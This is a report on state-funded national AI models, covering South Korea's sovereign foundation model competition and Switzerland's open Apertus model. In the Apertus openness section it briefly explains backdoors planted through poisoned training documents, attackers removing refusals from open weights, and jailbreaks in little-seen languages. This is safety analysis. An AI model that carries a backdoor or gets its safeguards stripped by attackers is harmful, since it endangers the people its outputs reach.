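Fifteen consortia applied by the 21 July 2025 deadline, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition Ignites for Sovereign AI Development*. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) names the five winners' leaders: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of the country's main search company) and NC AI (part of a games company). Each leads a group of firms and universities. In Upstage's group, Lablup runs the chips, Flitto builds training data and Nota compresses the finished model, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

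The ministry planned to spend about 200 billion won (some $130 million at 1,500 won to the dollar) on chips, research and data (Asia Business Daily). The only detailed breakdown is in *South Korea Selects Five Consortia for Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, so its figures need some caution. Each team was to receive shared datasets worth 10 billion won and another 2.8 billion won to collect its own data. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were also competing, were to supply leased chips to the other three teams until early 2026.

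In 2026 the state provided each team with 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of the year and about 1,000 in the second. Renting 1,000 of them for six months costs about 40 billion won, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). At that rate, six months of chips for three teams costs about 120 billion won, more than half of the original budget for five teams.

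Each model was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best systems from the previous six months, according to Particle.news. No Korean model has come close to that on Artificial Analysis's general index. In January 2026 the best Korean model scored 32 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 51, as 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. In August the best Korean model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. The best Korean score therefore rose from 63 to 75 per cent of the leader's, although Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so the two dates may not be comparable. In practice the ministry ranked the teams against one another, so a team could stay in the competition without reaching 95 per cent.

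### What the teams agreed to publish

Openness was one of the selection criteria, along with performance and effect on the wider industry. The ministry said that all five winners had proposed open-source policies that let other companies use their models commercially. When the ministry added another team in February 2026, its head of AI policy, Kim Kyung-man, said, "We will release all areas from the model to the software as open source" (Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI" (Comprehensive)*). He said this covered model weights, code and the libraries that make the model run efficiently.

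His list leaves out the training data, so a team can keep its promise without publishing a fully open model. A team would also have gained little by publishing its training data, because the later evaluations gave no separate points for openness. The closest criterion in the August 2026 evaluation was worth 15 points out of 100 and covered a team's wider effects and its plans to contribute to the industry.

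Even so, the competition seems to have changed LG's licence terms. The licences for its earlier EXAONE models let companies study them but not use them commercially. To win state support, LG had to allow commercial use. Of the five countries, South Korea has the clearest case of public money loosening a developer's terms, because the same company's models can be compared before and after. Pressure from free Chinese models may also have led LG to loosen its terms. SK Telecom went further and released A.X K1 under Apache 2.0. Permission to use a model commercially can still come with conditions, as it does for Mistral Large 4.

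*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tests whether language models can imitate the answers of Korean survey respondents. It compares LG's open-weight K-EXAONE with Google's closed Gemini 3.5 Flash, because researchers can keep one version of an open-weight model and rerun it indefinitely. It also notes that LG has not disclosed when K-EXAONE's training data ends, which matters when a survey may already be in that data.

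### Why Naver Cloud lost its place

The five teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025, and the ministry announced the results on 15 January 2026. Benchmark tests were worth up to 40 points, expert opinions 35 and user opinions 25. LG came first in all three, with 33.6, 31.6 and 25, according to ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026).

The ministry had intended to drop one team but dropped two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. NC AI scored poorly on performance and usefulness. Naver Cloud was among the top four on points, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển*, a Vietnamese-language report from the Korean public broadcaster, says Naver Cloud had directly used part of a model from China's Alibaba. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*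 says Naver Cloud had fine-tuned foreign models, that is, trained them further. Fine-tuning suggests that the whole model began as someone else's, while KBS World describes one borrowed part inside a larger system.

According to ZDNet Korea, the ministry said the model failed the requirement on weights. The ministry defined an independent model as one whose developer carries out the entire process, from designing the architecture and building the data to setting initial weights and training them, which excludes fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

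With only three teams left, the ministry announced an extra round to fill a fourth place and invited unsuccessful teams to apply. Naver Cloud said it would neither reapply nor object, and NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, also declined. *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026) cites an industry insider as saying that the round had come abruptly and that many companies saw small returns for the risk. It also cites someone at a start-up as saying that just forming and running a large consortium was a heavy burden. The start-up Motif Technologies won the place in February, with the same support as the others.

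### Independence when the parts are free

Developers can borrow a model's design, weights, training text or training software free of charge. The Korean rule strictly limits borrowed weights but allows developers to borrow nearly everything else.

Entrants in the competition have built on published foreign designs. Upstage's first entry, Solar Open, is a mixture of experts that sends each token to 8 of 128 parts plus one that always runs. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that this stays close to the proven designs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. SK Telecom's second entry, A.X K2, handles long documents with a method from China's DeepSeek. A small added network picks out 2,048 earlier positions that matter for the current token, and the model ignores the others. SK Telecom changed how it trains the added network, which reduced the computation for that step. Using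 a published method creates hardly any dependence on DeepSeek, which cannot withdraw it.

Training text is harder to reconcile with the ministry's definition, which includes building the data. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom's largest English source was a collection Nvidia had published. SK Telecom also used other developers' open models to write some of its synthetic text. When it later trained the model to give answers that people prefer, a grading program compared each answer with one from a "strong external model" that the report does not name. Like K2 Horizon, A.X K2 may therefore have acquired traits from other models. SK Telecom collected its 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean web text itself, but no team could easily do the same for English.

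There are good reasons to treat weights differently. Borrowed weights come from training that nobody in South Korea observed, on data that nobody there chose. The state also wants firms that know how to train a large model, and a firm shows this by training one. The rule is practical to check, because outsiders can compare the weights of two published models number by number.

However, a component under a permissive licence remains free to use, and rebuilding it takes chips that could have improved something else. Abu Dhabi's IFM and India's Sarvam both built on foreign base models before training their own from scratch, which the Korean rule does not allow. The rule is a better test of skill than of independence, since all the chips the state provides come from Nvidia.

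Solar Open 2 is a borderline case under the rule. Upstage copied 5.69 billion of the model's 250 billion parameters, about 2.3 per cent, from Solar Open and started the rest from random numbers. The ministry accepted the model, presumably because the copied weights were Upstage's own. In a trial on a slightly smaller model, the copied weights let Upstage reach a given error after 12.6 billion tokens instead of 21.5 billion. That saving of 8.9 billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the roughly 12 trillion used in the full training, though the trial stopped early and the advantage may have grown later.

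Motif went furthest in pursuing independence. It developed its own architecture, tokenizer, training algorithm and low-level chip software, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. But in the next evaluation, experts checked only whether each team met a minimum standard of independence.

### The August 2026 evaluation

The ministry announced the results of the second evaluation on 18 August 2026. It still gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user ratings, but changed how they were awarded. Difficult tests from Artificial Analysis now accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a government body, ran tests for the other 15. Ten outside experts judged each team's technology, results and plans. The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and, for the first time, 185 members of the public.

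At first the ministry named only the three winners. Two days later it published the top score in each category, and on 27 August it released the full scores, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The scores appear in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
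| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif was eliminated despite having the best benchmark result. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that no single category had been decisive, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*, but the scores suggest that the user ratings were. Users gave Motif at least four points fewer than any other team. Without their ratings, Motif would have had 51.7 points, 0.1 behind Upstage in first place, and LG would have come last with 50.1.

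Whether the state was right to drop Motif depends on what the programme is for. The ministry wants the model to spread through the economy, and one that people find awkward will not, however well it does on tests. Upstage won credit for trying its model on the web portal Daum and for working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. SK Telecom won credit for putting its model into commercial services and specialised tools for defence, manufacturing and law. But a clumsy product is easier to fix than a weak model, and Motif developed the country's highest-scoring model. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ranking sixth among open-weight models worldwide. Officials announced that day that the gap with the leaders had narrowed, but that claim depends entirely on Motif 3.

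Ryu justified the programme by pointing to faster competition between systems such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and China's Kimi K3, and to countries that now restrict exports of AI for their own benefit. He also conceded that the format may no longer be suitable. He said officials agree that they should stop picking a few winners and reorganise the project so that Korean models can compete with the leading companies. He promised details once the government had settled its budget. Under the existing plan, a third evaluation will reduce the field to two teams in early 2027. In January, the ministry had said this would happen by the end of 2026.

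### The models

Each of the three remaining teams made its model much larger between the evaluations. The table gives parameter counts in billions, with the number active per token in brackets where the developer states it.

| Developer | Model in the January evaluation | Model in the August evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE, 236 (23) | K-EXAONE 2.0, 750 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1, 519 (33) | A.X K2, 688 (33) |
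| Upstage | Solar Open, 102 (12) | Solar Open 2, 250 (15) |

LG's model grew the most in size, and LG fell from first place to third. Its co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said the larger size was unavoidable because small models alone could not close the gap with the big foreign companies, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. He acknowledged that the improvement might look gradual and described it as a stage of technical testing. K-EXAONE 2.0's best result was ninth in the world on a measure of how rarely a model makes things up.

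SK Telecom's first model, A.X K1, was the largest Korean model. When it answered without reasoning at length, it scored below two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6, on all three Korean knowledge tests in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Its tokenizer was efficient, using an average of 527 tokens for a Korean text, compared with 812 for OpenAI's and 906 for Alibaba's.

A.X K2 improved greatly, as SK Telecom's own comparison shows. It took the other models' Terminal-Bench scores from Artificial Analysis.

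| Test | A.X K2 | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional knowledge) | 80.5 | 68.9 | 78.8 | 76.5 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 97.1 | 91.3 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 27.8 | 8.3 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 36.0 | Not given | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| BrowseComp, up to 10 searches (finding facts online) | 9.3 | Not given | 16.8 | 29.1 |

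SK Telecom's model is good at maths and Korean but poor at working by itself with a computer. The company attributes this weakness to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks.

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than its predecessor, because it had a fixed number of chips and a deadline. It had collected about 16 trillion tokens and kept the half it expected to teach the model most. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the EU threshold. The main run used 512 B200 chips for about 70 days, which implies that they ran at roughly a fifth of their top speed. That is below the 30 to 40 per cent assumed for Mistral Large 4, whose estimated training compute would be only just above the threshold at SK Telecom's rate.

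Upstage's Solar Open 2 can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. In Upstage's tests, it averaged 85.4 on nine Korean benchmarks, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4 Flash at 84.9. Upstage wrote three of the nine, but the lead is about as small on the other six. In English, it beat the previous Solar Open by a wide margin, scoring 70.4 per cent on a test of repairing real software, compared with 15.4 for the older model and 69.6 for Mistral Medium 3.5.

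Another comparison by Upstage is more relevant to the concern officials had when GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands as disputed. In a blind test on 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2 in 44 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-V4 Flash in 27 per cent. Solar Open 2's widest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety, where Upstage argues that the right answer depends on Korean perspectives and norms. The result supports the claim that a national model can be fluent in a way a foreign one is not, though Upstage designed the comparison and stood to benefit from the result. On ordinary knowledge tests, the best Korean models lead the best Chinese ones by a point or two, which is a thin margin on which to base a national programme.

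### How much safety counted

Safety had very little weight in the scoring. In the August evaluation, it was one of seven areas in NIA's tests, along with maths, knowledge, reading long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions, according to *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026). The seven areas were worth 15 points in total, so if they had equal weight, safety was worth about two points out of 100. The four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on these tests and SK Telecom led with 13.4, so safety can have made little difference between them. The experts praised LG's management of its model's risks, which may have raised its expert score. In January, the ministry assessed performance, cost efficiency, practical use and effects on the industry, according to ZDNet Korea.

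South Korea's AI Safety Institute, the state body set up to study the risks of advanced models, has no role in the published breakdown of points, so any testing it did had no effect on who stayed in the competition. The country's AI Basic Act sets legal duties separately. Naver, which has published its own safety framework, was eliminated in the first cut.

SK Telecom and Upstage train their models to be safe. SK Telecom sorted risky requests into 50 combinations of subject and task, wrote a specification for each, and generated model answers that followed it. Safety examples made up a little under 1 per cent of the 9 million examples used in that stage of training. During reinforcement learning, another model graded A.X K2's replies to hostile requests on nine aspects, including insults, adult content, illegal activity, hate and bias. The grading also took into account whether the replies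 were informative, so that A.X K2 would not learn to refuse everything. Upstage trained a separate safety model and merged its behaviour, along with that of 11 other specialist models, into Solar Open 2.

Safety results are harder to find. SK Telecom's main evaluation has six categories, from maths to agent tasks, and none covers safety. Upstage's benchmark tables cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, agents and Korean. The safety part of its comparison with DeepSeek tests whether the model recognises what Koreans consider harmful. Thousands of graded refusals are available for Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon, but SK Telecom's main results for A.X K2 include none.

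The harms SK Telecom names are mostly ones an ordinary user might encounter in a chat window. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once someone retrains its weights, and the ministry wants as many companies as possible to download them. The state is spending about 40 billion won per team on six months of chips, so it could afford to test copies of each model that have been retrained to be harmful, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

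## Switzerland: Apertus, a fully open model from public universities

Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Switzerland's national model, Apertus (Latin for "open"), in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Like Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon, it is fully open, but its developers also tried to leave out text whose owners objected to its use. Apertus therefore gives some idea of what developers give up by being careful about training data.

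### Public computing time and a full release

The public support includes time on Alps, the supercomputer that CSCS runs in Lugano. The team trained both models there from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips at once (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The larger model uses all its parameters for every token, so by the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) its training took about 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 1.5 times the figure for the K2 Horizon model that took the most compute, and a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold.

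When the team updated Apertus in 2026, it trained the larger model on only half the tokens it had planned, to free resources on the national supercomputer for the next version. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the project's share of public computing time is open to debate.

The team published the weights under Apache 2.0, along with checkpoints from different stages of training, the training code, the tests and the scripts that rebuild the training data. The data covers 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it is in languages other than English. The team adapted its tokenizer from one of Mistral's because, of the four it compared, that one spread the computation needed to process text most evenly across languages.

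### Honouring opt-outs after the fact

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may copy. Developers who respect these files usually check them only at the time of the crawl, so a page copied in 2016 stays in the training data even if its owner has since banned AI crawlers.

The Apertus team applied websites' bans on AI crawlers retroactively. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large public collections, and took the top million English sites and the top million non-English ones. It fetched each site's robots.txt as of January 2025, and if the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the multilingual ones.

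Where the team had no robots.txt for a site, it took this as consent and kept the site's text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of this choice on one large collection of web pages with images. Accepting only sites whose robots.txt the team had on file would have discarded about 96 per cent of the material, whereas excluding only sites known to have opted out removed about 2 per cent. A site owner who objects now can keep their text out of the next version, but cannot remove it from weights that people have already downloaded.

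### Personal data and toxic text

Next, the team searched the text for email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers, and replaced each one with a neutral marker. Automatic searches can find these because each follows a fixed pattern, but they do not catch a person's name or an account of someone's illness. The team skipped this step for maths and code, where harmless strings often look like personal data.

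The team also trained classifiers in nine languages to detect bias, violence and abuse, and dropped the worst-scoring 5 per cent of documents in each language. It did not apply this filter to languages with little text online, because it needed to keep the material.

### Making the model forget its sources

A model can learn passages so well that it repeats them word for word, which is a problem if they are private or under copyright. The team tried to prevent this with the Goldfish objective, a small change to how training measures error:

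loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log P(token, given the preceding text)

P is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the sum runs over the N tokens that count. Ordinary training counts every token, while the Goldfish version leaves out about one in 50, chosen by a calculation on the 50 preceding tokens. A passage that appears many times therefore has the same gaps each time, and training never corrects the model's guesses there. A 500-token page has about ten gaps, so a model with an even chance of filling each one correctly would reproduce the page exactly about once in a thousand attempts.

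To test this, the team inserted passages from out-of-copyright books into the training data, repeating them between 1 and 128 times. It reports that the objective suppressed word-for-word recall even after 128 repetitions, with little effect on the model's abilities. Recall of famous texts is harder to suppress because they circulate in many slightly different copies, which may have different gaps. The objective also doesn't stop a model from paraphrasing its training data.

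### What the restrictions cost

The team's clearest measurement of the effect of data restrictions concerns licences in post-training. It took a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and trained it further on a public collection of example conversations, then repeated this without the datasets whose licences forbid commercial use, require derived works to carry the same licence, or are unclear.

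| Test | Before licence filtering | After licence filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.8 | 39.1 |
| MMLU, strict marking | 51.3 | 25.3 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 47.9 | 50.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| Average of all 13 tests | 46.6 | 43.5 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the average loss at 5.8 per cent, but the averages they quote match the scores on a single test of social bias. Across all 13 tests, the loss is about 6.7 per cent. It comes entirely from the two MMLU tests, as the average of the other 11 did not change. On a multilingual version of MMLU, the score fell only from 52.9 to 50.0, so part of the drop may reflect how the model formatted its answers.

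The experiment does not cover the web opt-outs, which affected far more text. But before post-training, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus averaged 67.5 on six tests of general language understanding, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. The careful data policy does not seem to have lowered its scores much at that stage.

### A Swiss charter with a Chinese judge

On most subjects, the team trained the assistant using existing standards for correct, helpful and harmless answers. For moral and political questions, it wrote the Swiss AI Charter, whose 11 articles draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. One article requires the model to refuse harmful requests. Another requires that humans keep final control and that the AI not develop interests of its own, including self-preservation.

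The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3 per cent agreed with each article. Few people would object to clear answers or to preventing harm, so such high agreement is not very informative. A harder question would have been what the model should do when two articles conflict. In a separate question, respondents ranked factual accuracy and sound reasoning as by far the most important principle.

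To apply the charter, the team first had a model pick out the controversial prompts in a public collection. On a sample labelled by volunteers, its choices matched the human labels 73 per cent of the time. The team then added prompts from two other collections, which brought the controversial set to nearly 73,000. Several Llama and Qwen models wrote answers to these prompts, as did Apertus itself. A judge model read the charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9. The training algorithm turned each score into a reward:

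reward = share of Apertus's own ten sample answers that scored no higher

Training then made answers with high rewards more likely. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was used to score how well each answer followed the Swiss charter. Because the charter and the scoring instructions are public, outsiders can repeat the scoring with a different model and see where the results differ.

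### Safety tests, and what deployers must do

For the first release, the team ran standard safety benchmarks and tested the model by hand for malicious and misguided use. It used the charter to define nine classes of harm, including discrimination, exploitation, dangerous misinformation and poor responses to self-harm. It also found faults in some existing safety tools, including a detector that wrongly marked a response as toxic.

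Before version 1.5, the team added more manual tests, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, insurgency, disinformation campaigns, sexual abuse, health advice and defamation of private individuals. They also tested for hidden instructions in images, a new risk because version 1.5 accepts images. These tests covered a wider range than Abu Dhabi's tests of K2 Horizon, which left out weapons of mass destruction. Manual testing can reveal serious failures, but it gives little idea of how often a model fails, and its results depend heavily on the testers' skill.

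The team expects deployers to do much of the safety work. The safety advisory warns that Apertus may invent facts or produce toxic text, and says organisations should use it "only after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". The team's recommended system prompt, which is text given to the model before every conversation, includes a summary of the charter, but deployers can change it or leave it out.

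Since version 1.5, anyone downloading the model from the official page must first accept an acceptable-use policy. The team can then notify these users of updates, which partly makes up for being unable to recall published weights. But the Apache licence also lets people pass on copies, and those who get the model that way don't see the acceptance form.

### The argument that openness earns trust

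Supporters of full openness often compare it to open-source software. Anyone can read the source code, rebuild the program and check that the result matches the released version. Hernández-Cano and colleagues similarly claim that Apertus's complete transparency allows audits at every step of its development.

The Apertus team searched its post-training data for questions from the tests it planned to use and found hundreds of translated test problems, which would have inflated the model's scores. Anyone can repeat this audit on the published data. AI Singapore, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, chose Apertus as one of its base models partly because researchers need to know exactly what data a model was trained on.

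In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026), Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues disputed the comparison with software. All four are at ETH Zurich, which helped build Apertus, and Florian Tramèr advised the team behind the first version. The paper reviews existing research and contains no experiments. It lists Apertus 1.5 among the fully transparent models and mentions its use of an AI judge as an example of a component that outsiders cannot inspect.

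The main objection is that nobody can confirm that published weights came from the published data and code. Retraining is too expensive for almost everyone, and even with identical data it would produce slightly different weights. A dishonest developer could therefore publish clean data and release weights trained on something else.

Reading the training data would not settle whether a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. Earlier research has shown that a few documents can plant one. The Apertus team deliberately put a small amount of poisoned text into its own training data to study the effect, and published that text separately. Outsiders can find it because the team said where it was, but they would have had little chance of finding a secret set in 15 trillion tokens.

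Apertus does offer a partial check. Someone with enough chips could train from one published checkpoint to the next on the published data and see whether the result is close to the published one. This would make a large deception riskier but wouldn't rule out a small one. Zingg and colleagues hope for a stronger guarantee from attested training, in which the chips themselves sign a record of the code, data and resulting weights. So far, researchers have shown this only for small models and for further training of existing ones. The public can check the signed record only if the developer also publishes the code, data and weights, so full openness could become more valuable as the technique improves.

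### The argument that it helps attackers

Zingg and colleagues also argue that openness makes attacks easier and repairs harder. A developer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines, which protects everyone who installs the update. With a model, further training often only hides a flaw, and retraining from the beginning is too expensive to do for each one. Updates also do little to protect potential victims, because someone who wants a model's help in building a weapon will keep the old version, and the people at risk may never have used the model.

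Publishing training data helps attackers somewhat. Several studies have found that harmful requests succeed more often in languages that a model has seen little of, probably because it understands the request without recognising it as harmful. Apertus's main training run covered 1,811 languages, but the first version's post-training covered only 149. Since the team publishes its data, an attacker can see which languages to try. Without the data, an attacker could still find them by trial and error, which is easy when the model runs on their own machine.

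Most of the danger comes from the weights, because an attacker can use them to train away the model's refusals. Mistral and SK Telecom also publish weights. The evidence that open data and code add much to this risk is weaker, and Zingg and colleagues call for research to measure it. Their argument is therefore stronger against publishing weights at all than against publishing the data and code as well.

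Full openness also brings a legal risk, because anyone can search the training data for copyrighted work. A copyright holder who suspects a closed developer has to prove what was in the data. Open developers therefore have a strong reason to honour opt-outs, but the risk also gives closed developers a strong reason not to release their data.

Zingg and colleagues think the right level of openness depends on the user. Weights alone may be enough for users who want to run and adapt a model themselves, while they suggest that a closed model may be safer for people with little technical skill. A government could inspect a closed model privately, but they warn that its approval would mean little unless it could connect the weights to the data it had examined.

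### Version 1.5 and who uses Apertus

The three institutions released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. They trained the original small model on roughly 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on roughly 2 trillion more. The new models accept images and sound, can reason at length before answering, and handle 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. In the team's tests, reasoning at length raised the small model's maths scores by up to 20 points. Only the small model received a separate round of training on the charter.

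Swissinfo reports that Apertus had passed 4 million downloads on Hugging Face by its first anniversary. The model gpt-oss-120b gets that many in about six weeks. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 organisations running Apertus and more than 100 adapted versions. The most notable public user is the canton of Ticino, which has decided to use Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office handles personal papers in many languages, so it needs accuracy and control over where the data goes. Artificialy, a Ticino company that works extensively with Apertus, often prefers it for translation between Switzerland's four national languages.

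One of these is Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. The team assembled nearly 47,000 Romansh training examples for the first Apertus, and in version 1.5 it tried to stop the model from mixing the varieties. Few commercial developers would have done this work, or built a model for the Emirati dialect as TII did.

### Too weak to use?

Weeks after the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and said it could not answer basic questions. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, who favours the model, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at release. In the team's own tests, the large model still trails open-weight models of similar size in programming, maths and reasoning.

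Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found that version 1.5 gives more useful answers and more readily admits when it lacks information, but still falls short on the measure that matters most to Liip, whether the sources support every part of an answer. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) says the agency ran the model in production on ZüriCityGPT, its search tool for citizens' questions. A manager told Swissinfo, however, that Liip had not used the model for clients because it wasn't ready. Both statements can be true if ZüriCityGPT is Liip's own project and not a client's. The manager added that some errors came from the search software around the model, and that in one case this software selected an outdated population figure for Zurich.

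Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is meant to give organisations something transparent to build on, not to compete with private companies' frontier models. This aim is reasonable for translation, where the model is already good enough. It works less well for companies that want an AI to carry out tasks by itself, because they can download a stronger open-weight model for free and most will not need to see its training data.

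AI Singapore's Leslie Teo attributes part of the gap to the data a fully open developer has to give up. The team's technical reports suggest that the large model's learning rate, the size of each adjustment to its weights, may also have contributed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspected they had set it too low, and said a tight schedule had kept them from testing more values. Xu and colleagues doubled the rate for version 1.5 and found that the higher rate worked better. Version 2.0, due in 2027, will be a better test of how much the data restrictions affect performance, because the team can start again with what it has learned.

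## Why sovereignty and public money favour open release, and what pulls the other way

Developers in all five countries publish weights, though the countries pay for their models in very different ways. Most government-backed developers elsewhere also publish theirs. The CNAS Sovereign AI Index identified 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China. The developers of 43 had published weights or said they would, and only three projects were clearly closed. These figures are for January 2026 and come from *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post in the newsletter Consensus Drift by Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index.

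### What the count covers

To be included in the CNAS index, a project needs documented state support, an explicit national aim, such as security, prosperity or the survival of a language, and substantial AI work. CNAS requires only $250,000 of public money for a model project, because a higher threshold would exclude poorer countries. If a government does not disclose the budget, CNAS looks for a documented route by which public money or computing time reaches the project, and then judges its scale. The index excludes projects from before December 2022.

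| Release status in January 2026 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Weights published under a permissive licence | 26 |
| Weights published with restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use | 11 |
| Announced as open but not yet released | 6 |
| Closed | 3 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Only 37 projects, or 74 per cent, had put weights online. The closed ones were SoberanIA in Brazil, at least when it launched; Moein, which Oman's government uses internally; and an administrative pilot by Viettel in Vietnam. The index probably misses some closed projects, because CNAS works from public sources and a ministry that trains a model for its own staff has little reason to announce it. Germany, which already had an open project in SOOFI, added another open model, Kolibri, in October 2026.

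The count gives every project equal weight, however good its models are. CNAS reported in August that about two-thirds of government-backed models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and a developer gives up little income by publishing a small model that few people would pay for. Some of them are still useful. Ticino's adapted version of Apertus translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

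The count also does not show that state support causes openness, because it has no comparison group of private developers in the same countries. Some projects are open because they build on an existing open model, and developers generally release such work under the original model's licence.

### The reasons for openness, tested on the five countries

Taxpayers who have paid for a model can reasonably expect to use it. This argument fits Switzerland's Apertus best. It also had some effect in India, where Sarvam promised to publish after public criticism, and in South Korea, where LG dropped its ban on commercial use to win state support.

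France is the exception, because Mistral released a closed flagship model after Bpifrance had invested. The form of the funding may explain the difference. A grant raises the question of what the public gets in return, while a shareholder owns part of the company and may lose if it publishes its weights. Sarvam's co-founder defended the closed model on those grounds but did not satisfy his critics. Publicly funded developers also seldom release more than the weights, as with BharatGen.

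Governments most often give independence from a supplier as their reason for favouring open release. CNAS (2026) finds that countries increasingly see open weights as the most practical way to avoid being tied to one vendor. Chatham House links the interest in open models to mistrust of American law, especially the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities make a US company hand over data it stores abroad. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* illustrates what customers give up when they use a closed service: in January a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, to news organisations suing it over copyright.

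But independence explains why a government would want to use an open model, not why it would publish its own. One reason to publish is to avoid losing access to a model the state has backed. If Sarvam or Upstage went bankrupt or passed to a foreign owner, the published weights would still be available, whereas a government that had relied on a private contract might have to fight for its copy.

Some supporters argue that people trust what they can inspect. In a Linux Foundation survey on sovereign AI, 69 per cent of respondents, and 80 per cent of those in Europe, named transparency and auditability as a benefit of open source. It was the most commonly named benefit, though the foundation hosts open-source projects and so has an interest in that answer. The argument works only for fully open models, and the only ones from the five countries are Apertus and Abu Dhabi's K2 Horizon.

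Openness also helps a latecomer that would struggle to sell access. Developers who adopt a free model improve it and build products around it, at no cost to its maker. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, calls this useful "for a company trying to catch or displace an incumbent". Mistral is the clearest success, an unknown start-up that gained credibility by releasing a free 7-billion-parameter model in 2023. BharatGen also published the weights of its Param2 model, but few people downloaded them. The strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, so a national developer no longer stands out by being open and has to offer something else, such as better performance in Korean or hosting in Europe.

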